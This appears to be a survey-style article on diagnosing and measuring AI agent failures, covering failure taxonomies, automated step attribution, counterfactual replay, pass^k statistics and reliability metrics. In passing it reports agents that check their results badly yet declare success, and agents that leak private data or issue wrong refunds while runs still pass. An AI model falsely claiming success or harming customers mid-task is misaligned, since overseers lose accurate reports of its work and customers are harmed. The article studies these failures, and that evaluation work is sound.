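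Their choice better explains how this run ended because, according to the log, the agents worked around the earlier problem. But step 3 is still useful to know about, because the team wouldn't have needed FileSurfer if WebSurfer had been able to read the documents. A developer who sees only the label at step 33 might fix the file path but not the browsing problem.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a third definition of the cause, the error that best explains the outcome. Bi and colleagues observe that a failure can have an onset, a visible symptom and a point at which it decides the result, and that Who&When generally marks the onset. In one Who&When run, the label is at step 4, where WebSurfer had retrieved only a page of search results. Bi and colleagues consider this a plausible stage in a search and put more weight on steps 11 and 15, where WebSurfer kept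 clicking the same page and learned nothing new. A content filter eventually stopped the run, and someone could reasonably blame the filter instead, since nobody knows whether the agent would have escaped the loop.

To avoid arguments about what caused a failure, one group of researchers built a collection of 303 failed runs by taking successful runs and inserting an error that made each one fail. They know the correct label for each run because they caused the failure. However, they spread the errors roughly evenly across their categories, so the collection can't show which errors are common in practice.

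First-error labels will probably become less useful as agents get better at correcting themselves, because more early errors will have no effect on the result. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports supporting evidence from 3,211 failed runs in which agents debated in rounds. Isolated first-round mistakes were less important than failures to correct errors or reach a sound joint decision, and many problems appeared only after the agents had seen one another's answers.

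### Several labels per run

Another approach is to list every kind of failure in a run without choosing the decisive one. Cemri and colleagues did this in MAST, a taxonomy for systems of several agents. They developed it through open coding of 150 runs, and it has 14 failure modes in three groups:

- *System design*, which includes repeating steps, losing the conversation history and not recognising when to stop.
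- *Misalignment between agents*, which includes failing to ask for clarification, drifting off the task and acting against one's own reasoning.
- *Task verification*, which includes stopping too early and checking the result badly.

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied these labels to 310 runs of ITBench, in which an agent diagnoses computer outages. Recall here is the share of the true causes that the agent named.

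| Model | Runs | Mean recall | Failure modes per failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 |

They conclude that stronger models have isolated failures that are easier to repair, while in weaker models one error leads to another. The counts are consistent with this but don't prove it, because a list of failure modes doesn't show whether one caused the next.

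The study also labelled successful runs, which AgentRx's dataset does not include. More than 90 percent of Kimi K2's successful runs contained repeated steps. Repetition is often sensible in this job, because an engineer may check the same measurement several times to see whether a service is recovering. Anyone who read only the failed runs could easily have mistaken the repetition for a cause of failure.

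*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that incorrect verification, in which the agent checks its result badly and declares success, was the failure mode that best separated failed from successful runs. It appeared in 66 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14 percent of its successful ones. For the other two models, it appeared in 83 percent of failed runs against 43 percent of successful ones, and in 94 percent against 50 percent.

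Sebin and colleagues call this mode "fatal" in one part of their article and list it as recoverable in another. Both descriptions have some support, because the mode is much more common in failed runs but also occurs in up to half of the successful ones. The label is also weak evidence of what caused a failure. An agent that confidently submits a wrong diagnosis has, almost by definition, checked it badly, so the label partly restates that the run failed. Better checking might have saved the run, or it might have exposed the mistake without leading the agent to the right answer. The article reports no measure of agreement between annotators for these labels.

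UniACE, the framework that runs seven benchmarks, also allows several labels per run. Zhu and colleagues divide its six categories into two groups:

- *Decision errors* are output that the software can't parse, invalid tool calls, and "reasoning deficits", meaning valid actions that don't serve the goal.
- *Execution errors* are running out of steps, running out of time, and a history too long for the model to take in.

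A language model assigns the labels after reading the trajectory, any error message and the grader's reasoning. Reasoning deficits were the most common label for Gemini 3 Flash (52.1 percent), GPT-5 mini (49.2 percent) and Qwen3-235B (71.6 percent). DeepSeek-V3.2 was the exception, with more parsing failures (37.8 percent) than reasoning deficits (31.8 percent). Running out of steps accounted for 32.4 percent of GPT-5 mini's labels.

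These are shares of labels, not of runs. If ten runs all have a reasoning deficit and five also run out of steps, there are 15 labels, and reasoning deficits make up 67 percent of them even though every run has one. Reasoning deficit is also a very broad category. AgentRx would divide such errors among misread output, invented information and misunderstood goals, which may need different repairs.

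The accuracy of the labels is also unclear. Zhu and colleagues compared their model judge's pass-or-fail verdicts with people's and found a κ of 0.95, but the comparison didn't cover causes, which are probably harder to judge. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that model judges disagreed about the detailed causes even when given the same final answers and the same definitions of failure.

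### Faults outside the agent, and how much harm they did

Labels like these can make a problem in the environment look like the agent's mistake. In one UniACE task, the agent had to name the current headmaster of a British school. On the live web, the school's site refused its requests three times, and the agent ran out of steps without an answer. The same model answered correctly when it used saved copies of the same pages. UniACE has no category for a blocked page, so "ran out of steps" is the obvious label for the live run. AgentRx's "guardrails triggered" would describe it better.

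Other environmental faults produce no error message. An agent using the live web gave the wrong name for the richest person in China because it relied on an out-of-date search result. This looks like a mistake by the model if you see only the score. Zhu and colleagues traced it to the search result by comparing the live run with one that used saved pages.

The task can also be at fault. Missing information is AgentRx's largest category for τ-bench, with 13 of the 39 failed runs. The Amazon team found that many of the benchmark's shop instructions lack necessary detail. In some of the 13 runs the agent probably should have asked another question, and in others the simulated customer may have had no answer to give, but the category doesn't distinguish between the two. The nine categories also don't include one for a mistaken verdict, so an annotator who trusts the verdict has to find an error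 even in a run that was wrongly marked as failed.

Most of these taxonomies also leave out severity. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) proposes a separate label for the consequence of an error: an unsafe side effect, a privacy leak, a wrong final state, unnecessary cost, or no impact. Using the wrong customer number is the same kind of mistake whether it wastes one lookup or sends someone's address to a stranger. If the agent leaks the address but still completes the task, the run can pass, and a study of failed runs will miss the leak.

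No general list of failure modes will cover every environment. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Three of MAST's failure modes, including lost conversation history, don't arise in that setting, but some new ones do. In *LiveGeo*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) test agents in simulated cities where traffic and opening hours change during the task. They needed a category for agents that don't check whether their information is still true.

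Specific labels can also make it easier to see what to fix. For ITBench, Jha and colleagues recorded whether the agent encountered the component that caused the outage, then whether it examined that component, blamed it and named it in the final report. They also checked whether the agent fetched the supporting evidence and used it. The agents seldom ignored evidence they had fetched, but they often never fetched it, so a better search procedure would help more than better reasoning about the results.

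## Can software find the step that caused a failure?

Labelling failed runs by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to give the job to software. They call this *automated failure attribution*. The software receives a failed trajectory with steps 1 to *n* and names one step, ŝ. If several agents worked together, it also names the agent responsible. Researchers compare these answers with a labelled step, s*, and a labelled agent:

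- *Exact step accuracy* is the share of runs in which ŝ = s*.
- *Accuracy within r steps* is the share in which ŝ is at most *r* steps from s*.
- *Agent accuracy* is the share in which the software names the labelled agent.

Suppose the label is step 33 and the software picks step 31, where the same agent was acting. The software has missed the exact step, but it is right within three steps and right about the agent. Identifying the agent is usually easiest. On the Magentic-One runs in AgentRx's dataset, Barke and colleagues report 71.2 percent accuracy for agents but at most 36.4 percent for exact steps.

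### Results since Who&When

The 2025 paper that introduced Who&When tested three ways of prompting a language model to find the decisive error in a failed run. The model either read the whole trajectory at once, went through it step by step until it found the error, or repeatedly chose which half contained the error. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the best accuracy at identifying the exact step was 25.5 percent on the 126 runs by automatically generated teams of agents and 8.8 percent on the 58 runs by hand-built teams. Always answering "the last step" would have scored 12 percent on the hand-built teams.

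By October 2026, published methods had reached about 52 and 29 percent. Part of the progress came from models trained for the task, such as the 8-billion-parameter model in *AgenTracer*, which beat much larger general models on Who&When by up to 18.18 percent. Other methods list suspicious steps and then choose among them, but the list often leaves out the right step. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), the list used for the final choice included the right step in 42.0 percent of 869 runs, so the method's exact accuracy cannot exceed 42.0 percent. A random list of the same size would have included it in 14.2 percent of runs.

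Accuracy also depends on where the labels tend to fall. Naagarajan and Streif labelled failed τ-bench runs and found that on several sets, a rule that always names the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time. In most of these runs, the agent gave up while the task was still possible, so no single action had ruined it. By convention, they labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is near the end. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule that ignores the content of the run. The best published methods on Who&When easily beat such rules, which score only 16 and 12 percent there.

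### How AgentRx works

AgentRx doesn't ask a judge to find the error unaided. It first collects evidence of broken rules, in five stages:

1. It converts the log to a common format, so the same software can diagnose different agents.
2. A language model writes *global constraints*, which are rules for the whole run based on the tool descriptions and, if there is one, the policy document.
3. At each step, the model writes *dynamic constraints* based on the task and what has happened so far.
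4. AgentRx checks each step against the constraints that apply to it. Code checks simple matters such as whether two values are equal, and a model checks the rest. Each violation goes into a log with its step number and the evidence.
5. A model judge reads the task, the trajectory and the violation log, along with yes/no questions about each failure category. It names the first step whose violations are enough to explain the failure, and gives it a category.

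In one τ-bench run, the agent looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx wrote a constraint that the number must match the tool's output, recounted the available options, and recorded a violation because the numbers differed. The judge can ignore a violation if the rest of the run shows that it didn't matter.

The table compares exact step accuracy with that of the same kind of judge without the added evidence. Both used GPT-5.

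| Source of failed runs | Median steps per run | Judge alone | AgentRx, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Flash | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Other collections | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

Barke and colleagues also report an average relative gain of 75 percent over a Who&When prompt from prior work, which they adapted to their own definition of the critical step. On τ-bench, for example, accuracy rose from 18.8 to 42.7 percent, a relative gain of 127 percent. But the judge alone scored 29.9 percent, so much of that gain doesn't come from the constraints. Averaged over the four sources, AgentRx's relative gain over the judge alone is about 19 percent.

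Even that is probably too favourable, because the best setting differs by source and was chosen using the same runs on which it was measured. The Flash figure comes from a setting that used the category questions without the violation log. It is also high partly because the runs are short.

AgentRx is weaker at naming the category of failure, with accuracies between 46 and 66 percent. Missing information is the largest category in the τ-bench runs, and the judge never identified it correctly in the settings that Barke and colleagues broke down by category. Another recurring problem is that AgentRx can select a real violation that was only a consequence of the original error. In one Magentic-One run, the Orchestrator planned as if a PDF had been downloaded when it had not. AgentRx attributed the failure to a content filter that stopped the team much later, at step 51.

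The simpler version of AgentRx, which writes all its constraints at once, is cheap enough to use on every failed run. It costs about $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone.

### How replay tests a cause

Under the usual definition, an error is decisive if correcting it would have changed the outcome. Most annotators and judges only read the transcript and imagine what would have happened. The transcript shows that the error came before the failure, but not that the agent would have succeeded without it.

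*Counterfactual replay* tests the claim. The researcher restores the files, database and conversation to their state just before the suspected step, replaces the agent's action with a corrected one, and lets the same agent continue. Language models vary from run to run, so the researcher repeats this several times. A control group starts from the same state but keeps the original action:

effect of the correction = success rate after the corrected action − success rate after the original action

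In the invented jacket exchange, the agent sent a malformed lookup at step 2 and misread the available colours at step 5. A researcher could test both steps with 20 continuations per group.

| Step | Successes with the original action | Successes with the corrected action | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: malformed lookup | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 0 points |
| 5: misread list | 3 of 20 | 16 of 20 | +65 points |

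The misreading caused the failure, not the malformed lookup. The control group matters most at step 2. An agent restarted there reads the product list again, usually correctly, so 60 percent of its runs succeed whether or not anyone fixes the lookup. Without the control group, fixing the lookup would appear to make most runs succeed.

The number of continuations matters too. With only five in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as even four successes against one about one time in five.

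### What replay studies have found

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used replay to score how well 13 models diagnose failures. The failed runs come from a simulated back office of an online shop, where agents issue refunds, handle recalls and correct stock records. Each model read a failed run and chose one step and a replacement for the agent's action there. The agent then continued five times from the replacement and five times from its original action.

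Across 62 failures, corrections from Grok 4.7 raised the success rate by 51.3 points, and those from the lowest-scoring model raised it by 32.3. No difference between models was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons. The results apply to failures that an agent repeats, because Canale and Soulis kept only those that happened again in most fresh attempts and the agent rarely escaped when restarted.

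In one run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and send an email about it, but the email was missing or incomplete. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and four or five of the five continuations from each rewrite succeeded, compared with one in the control group. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the outcome worse by changing a refund at step 42. None of its continuations succeeded, compared with three in the control group. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, which raised the number of successes from none to three.

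Repairs at different steps can fix the same failed run, so a successful repair doesn't identify where the failure began. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Correcting either step could repair the run, but a developer who wants to prevent similar failures would prefer to know about step 5.

Wang, Xie and Huo tested human labels in the same way. Their *TrajAudit* (2026) includes a dataset of 102 failed coding runs in which experts marked the earliest decisive error. For 30 randomly chosen runs, the annotators replaced the marked reasoning or action with a corrected version, without consulting the reference solution, and let the agent continue. All 30 succeeded. This is good evidence that correcting the marked step is enough to rescue a run, although the study had no control group that kept the original step, so some runs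 might have succeeded on a second try without the correction. The researchers also don't claim that the marked step was the only cause.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a method that needs no corrected action. The software goes back to a step and has the same model choose again many times. If the success rate rises, the original choice mattered. But choosing again at step 2 also changes everything after it, so a harmless early step can appear important. To avoid this error, Shah picks the latest step at which a new choice still makes a clear difference. Shah has validated the method only on small artificial models with known causes, so its accuracy on real agents is unknown.

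### Do judges point to the step where the run was lost?

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted a coding agent from many points in each failed run. They defined the value of a point as the agent's chance of success if it continues from there. They used 15,576 continuations to estimate how this value changed during each of 47 failed SWE-bench Verified runs. In one run, the value fell from 9 successes in 32 to none when the agent ran a file search at step 6 and turned to the wrong part of the code.

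Four model judges then read the same runs and gave 188 answers. In 26 answers the judges reported no mistake, and in the other 162 they named a step. At about two-thirds of the named steps, the agent's chance of success did not drop. Only seven answers named the step with the largest drop.

The first result, the two-thirds figure, is stronger than the second. It comes from comparing continuations on both sides of each named step. These comparisons often used only 16 continuations per side, so they could miss a small drop but would usually detect a collapse. The second result is weaker because Shen and colleagues found by simulation that their procedure identifies the largest drop exactly in only 28 percent of cases, so some of the judges' misses may be measurement errors.

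The judges tended to pick steps where a mistake was easy to see. The largest drop in value usually came early, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. It typically came at an ordinary reading step, after which the agent adopted a wrong idea. The judges more often chose the edit that put the idea into the code. A human annotator had a similar problem, since the value didn't drop at five of the ten human-labelled steps tested.

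The 30 successful repairs in *TrajAudit* don't necessarily contradict these results, because the two studies measured different effects. Shen and colleagues measured only the harm done by the agent's action. An expert's correction can rescue a run that was already going badly, even if the agent's action at that step made things no worse. The labels also came from different sources, mostly models in one study and experts in the other.

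The measured values were more useful than the judges' answers for deciding when to restart an agent. In a calculation based on the data, restarting at the best measured point raised the expected success rate from 44 to 57 percent. Restarting wherever a judge flagged a mistake lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because the two newest judges also flagged mistakes in eight of ten successful runs.

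### What does high accuracy on a labelled dataset show?

Replay can also produce labelled data in bulk. *Who&When Pro*, a much larger successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failed runs made from successful ones. It replayed each successful run up to a chosen step, inserted an error there, let the agent continue, and kept the run only if it then failed. The correct labels are therefore known, as in the smaller collection of 303 runs with inserted errors.

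However, the injected errors can be recognisable from their wording alone. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that reads each step separately, so it can't compare a claim with earlier evidence. It still found the injected error in all 311 runs of a text-game agent called ALFAgent and in 95.2 percent of 3,276 runs of another agent. GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8 percent of the ALFAgent runs.

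In nearly all the ALFAgent runs, the log contains no reasoning after the injected error, so a model can find the error by looking for the last step with reasoning. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels for these runs scored at least 99.7 percent. When they added relevant reasoning to the later steps, the trained models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 points, while GPT-4.1's fell by 4.2. The trained models had therefore learned to find where the reasoning stops, which wouldn't help on a natural failure.

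Separating training tasks from test tasks doesn't solve this. *ReCast* (2026), a method that learns to represent each step for attribution, trains on 5,006 of the *Who&When Pro* text runs and tests on 1,251, with no task in both sets. This split prevents a model from relying on remembered tasks, but the traces of injection recur across tasks, and Xu and Gao's classifier hadn't seen its test tasks either. A method that achieves high accuracy on such a split still needs to be tested on natural failures.

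Xu and Gao's results on another dataset suggest how large the difference could be. The most accurate method there found 77.8 percent of injected errors but only 30.9 percent of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 did slightly better on the natural ones. Some of this gap comes from the tasks, because every coding failure in the test was injected and most of the natural failures came from other kinds of work.

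Labels from model judges have a different weakness, because high accuracy on them mainly shows that a method agrees with the judge, including where the judge is wrong. Canale and Soulis found that GPT-6 Astra would have ranked first if they had scored each model by how often it chose the step most other models chose, although it ranked eighth at repairing runs.

Adding a second judge helps only if the judges make different mistakes. In the study by Shen and colleagues, two GPT-6 models gave identical answers on 52 of 57 runs, but one of them and two older OpenAI models all agreed on only 3 of the 57. The agreement between the two GPT-6 models is therefore not strong confirmation that their answers are right. A dataset built with model judges needs a sample of labels checked by people or, better, by replay.

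### The case for running the counterfactual, and its limits

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, November 2026) argues that replay should be the standard of evidence. Under this standard, anyone who claims that part of an agent's history caused a failure should change that part, hold the rest of the state fixed, and run the agent again. The paper would also accept a method that takes less computation if its developers had tested it against such experiments and reported its accuracy.

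They add that researchers must measure whether a restored state behaves like the original. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and ran a fixed script from each. Five copies of each saved state always behaved the same as one another. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20 percent of the time, because the saved states left out the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original.

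This experiment shows that comparing copies with one another is a poor check. Earlier replay studies may still have reached the right conclusions, since the mismatch never changed the final grade here and the experiment didn't involve a language model.

Replay has several practical limits:

- *Cost.* Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 continuations per failed run. Testing a single suspected step takes far fewer, such as the ten in *ReplayRCA*, but someone must first suspect the right step.
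- *Randomness.* Models run by an outside provider can give different answers to the same input even at their most predictable setting. Repeated continuations can still reveal a difference in success rates, but small effects need many of them.
- *State that can't be restored.* Nobody can unsend an email or bring back yesterday's version of a live website. Shah uses simulated tools for this reason. Even with sealed-off coding environments, Shen and colleagues could reproduce only 74 percent of the runs they tried, and they dropped the others.
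- *Interacting errors.* Some runs fail only because two steps both go wrong, and others go downhill gradually. Shen and colleagues classed 30 of their 47 failures as gradual, with no single step accounting for half of the loss.

Shah's method can divide responsibility between interacting errors. In one of the artificial tests, a run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30 percent of the time when the model chooses again. Starting from a failed run, redoing one of the steps lowers the chance of failure from 100 to 30 percent, and redoing the other as well lowers it to 9 percent. The step redone first gets credit for 70 percentage points and the second for 21. Averaging over both orders gives each step 45.5 points, which is its *Shapley value*. Shah's software estimated 44 and 45. The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of steps, which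 makes sampling necessary for long runs.

One way to save money is to have a cheap judge propose a step and use replay only to confirm it. When Shen and colleagues simulated this with GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge, replay confirmed the proposed step in only 40 of 940 trials, and the average number of continuations fell from 276 to 255.

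## How much does a score change when runs are repeated or conditions change?

Whole benchmark runs vary when repeated, just as replayed runs do, but most published scores come from a single run per task. A score can also change if someone rewords the task, a tool fails, or the test machine has more memory.

### At least once, or every time?

Researchers summarise repeated attempts at a task in two ways. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, such as coding tasks that come with tests. *pass^k* is the probability that all k attempts succeed. It suits customer service, where each customer gets one attempt and the company wants every attempt to succeed.

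Suppose an evaluator runs a task n times and the agent succeeds c times. The standard estimates come from counting the ways to pick k of those n runs:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. If 6 of 8 runs succeed and k = 3, there are 56 ways to pick three of the eight runs. Only two runs failed, so every pick includes at least one success, and the estimate of pass@3 is 1. Twenty of the picks contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 20/56, or about 0.36.

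These estimates are *unbiased*, meaning they are right on average over many sets of eight runs. Cubing the success rate of 0.75 instead gives 0.42. This method gives estimates that are too high on average, because overestimating the success rate raises the cube more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. An unbiased estimate can still be wrong in a particular case. If the agent's true success rate is 75 percent, it will fail all three runs in about one of every 64 sets of three, even though the estimate of pass@3 here is 1.

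For a whole benchmark, evaluators calculate the measure for each task and then average the results. They can't calculate it from the overall score alone. Suppose agent A has a 90 percent chance of success on every task, while agent B always solves the same 90 percent of tasks and never solves the rest. Both have an average score of 90 percent, but they differ on the measure.

| Attempts (k) | Agent A, pass@k | Agent A, pass^k | Agent B, pass@k | Agent B, pass^k |
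|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 73% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 35% | 90% | 90% |

A single run isn't enough to tell these agents apart. A company could give B the tasks it can do and send the others to people. Nobody can predict which customers A will fail, but a second attempt will usually fix the problem if someone notices it.

Real agents fall between the two. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 SWE-bench tasks. Every run scored between 17.3 and 18.7 percent, but the agent solved 32.7 percent of the tasks at least once. That share would have been about 18 percent for an agent like B, and about 70 percent for one with the same chance on every task. The published figures also imply that if the agent solved a task in one run, it had about a two-in-three chance of solving it in another.

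In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) credits τ-bench with introducing pass^k and cites its finding that agents with a 60 percent success rate on one attempt may be only 25 percent consistent over several.

### How far can chance move a score?

Even an agent like B gets a score that depends partly on luck, because the benchmark's tasks are only a sample of the tasks someone might have written. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the observed score and the one the agent would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. For one run on each of T tasks and a score of p, it is

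standard error = √(p(1 − p) / T)

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so a score of 75 percent has a standard error of about 4.6 points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends about twice that in each direction, from 66 to 84 percent. At the same score, the standard error is 5.3 points on the current version, Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks, and 1.9 points on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500.

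Repeating the runs helps only with part of this error. With K runs per task,

standard error = √((V + W/K) / T)

V measures how much the agent's true success rate, p, varies between tasks. W is the average of p(1 − p) across tasks, and it measures how much results vary between runs of the same task. If an agent has a 75 percent chance of solving each of the 89 tasks, V is zero, and running each task five times cuts the standard error from 4.6 points to 2.1. If it always solves the same 75 percent of tasks and fails the rest, W is zero, so repeated runs leave the standard error at 4.6 points and only adding tasks would reduce it.

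When two agents attempt the same tasks, much of the luck in the choice of tasks affects both equally, so variation between runs matters more. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured this variation with 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked. The standard deviation between runs was more than 1.5 points, so the difference between two single-run scores has a standard deviation of more than 2.1 points. A reported improvement of two or three points could therefore easily be noise.

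The six *SWE-agent* scores were much closer together, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. But the set of solved tasks changed enough between runs that the standard deviation would normally be about 1.4 points, so the close agreement was probably partly luck.

The variation in the 2026 study persisted at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token. Tiny rounding differences, which depend on what else the provider's servers are doing, can still change which token that is. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

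Scores on individual tasks can vary far more between runs than the average score does. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business software and gives partial credit. On one task, the same model scored 0.000 in one run and 0.679 in another, although the software was reset to the same state each time. Scores varied most on complex tasks that span several applications, where an early difference has more chances to grow.

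### Measuring more than the average

Two agents with the same average score can differ in how consistently they behave, which may matter to a buyer. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries judge their systems, and from this derived four dimensions of reliability, which they measure with 12 metrics.

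| Dimension | What it measures in an agent |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

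Outcome consistency depends on the agent's success rate p on each task:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five runs give 0.36. With only five runs, scores tend to be somewhat too high, since an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 instead of 0.

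The other consistency metrics compare pairs of runs. One compares how often the agent used each type of action, and another counts the edits needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other. The metric for resource use falls as spending and running time vary more between runs. The overall consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resource use.

Each robustness metric is a ratio, capped at 1:

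robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / normal accuracy

For predictability, the agent rates its confidence after finishing a task. If c is that confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

This rewards *calibration*, meaning that tasks with a stated confidence of 80 percent succeed about 80 percent of the time. It also rewards *discrimination*, meaning that the agent is more confident when it has succeeded than when it has failed. An agent that states 70 percent confidence on every task and succeeds on 70 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence ratings don't help anyone decide which results to check.

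Safety combines frequency and severity:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

The overall score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety because an agent that is harmless 99 percent of the time and catastrophic the other 1 percent would still have a good average.

The researchers applied the metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then had GPT-4o reword each task five times in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In a separate test, they changed the format of the data, so that "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM" and `flight_number`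 became `flightNumber`. In another, they injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 0.2.

### What changed in two years of new models

Accuracy rose steadily over those 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible gains on GAIA.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and agents often failed at tasks they had solved in another run. They chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. Costs were hard to predict, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can approach a task in more ways.

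Most models scored near the maximum on faults and changed formats. Their scores varied more when the instructions were reworded. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy, but on GAIA several lost a lot. A plausible reason is that a customer-service request in τ-bench leads to a small set of valid tool calls however the customer phrases it, while a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead the agent to run a different web search.

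Gupta also found that Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate on 20 simple tasks fell from 96.9 to 88.1 percent when the instructions were reworded. However, the reworded instructions also contained irrelevant details and mid-task corrections, so some of the drop may be due to harder tasks.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, sorting results by stated confidence was no better than random for most models, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A company that sends only low-confidence cases to a person would therefore miss many failures.

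Recent models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench. Their most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, and serious violations were rare.

The small gain in overall reliability partly reflects how the metrics work. Suppose an old model never solves a task and a new one solves it half the time. Outcome consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0, although the new model is more useful. This could also help explain why small models look consistent, since some may fail every time on some tasks. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar point about hard GAIA tasks. The pass^k metric doesn't have this problem, because it gives no credit for consistent failure, but it mixes ability with consistency, which Rabanser and colleagues wanted to avoid.

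The high scores for handling faults also show little about how agents cope when tools fail often, because most of the injected faults never reach the agent. In the published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault then retries the call itself up to three times, with a 30, 50 and 70 percent chance of success. Only 10.5 percent of the injected faults survive all three retries, so the agent sees a fault in about 2 percent of its calls rather than 20 percent.

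Rabanser and colleagues list other limitations. They used two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and a language model judged the safety violations. Other researchers could reasonably choose different metrics or weights. They also set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, so agents that work best at a higher temperature may be less consistent than these results suggest.

They respond to the objection that reliability needs no separate measurement because a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. They agree that a model with perfect accuracy is perfectly consistent, but current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and harder benchmarks keep appearing. Two models with the same imperfect accuracy can differ in consistency as much as agents A and B. This reply is convincing about consistency, but it doesn't show that improving reliability needs separate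 methods, since larger gains in accuracy might also improve it.

Another objection is that reliability isn't always desirable. For example, a brainstorming tool is useless if it produces the same ideas every time. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can drop or reweight any dimension of reliability. How much reliability is needed also depends on the job. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10 percent of tasks can still be a good assistant for a programmer who reviews every suggestion, but it would be a poor choice for issuing refunds unsupervised.

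### Faults with and without an error message

Tools fail in ordinary use too. Kapoor and colleagues found in logs from three of HAL's benchmarks that in roughly 40 percent of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file. *Fault injection* means causing such problems on purpose, so that evaluators can compare the same tasks with and without them. Fault-injection software sits between the agent and its tools and sometimes replaces a tool's real response.

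An agent can tell from a timeout or a server error that something went wrong, but other faults look like normal results. A flight search might return only the first two flights, or a stock level might be a day old. The agent would get the full list of flights if it searched again, but nothing in the response shows that it should.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OccuBench*, compared the two kinds on 382 tasks from 100 professional settings, including hospital triage and customs processing. Most of these settings have no public software to test on, so a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, simulates the tools' responses. The researchers inject faults by adding instructions to Gemini's prompt. By default, each run has two faults, each affecting two calls in a row, and the agent can get the correct result by retrying.

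The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by four of the nine models, and the average for all nine.

| Model | No faults | Faults with error messages | Faults without error messages | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6 | 75.9 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3 | 73.3 | 63.1 | 65.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 68.1 | 53.9 | 63.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1 | 50.0 | 40.6 | 40.1 |
| Average of nine | 67.5 | 62.6 | 53.4 | 54.4 |

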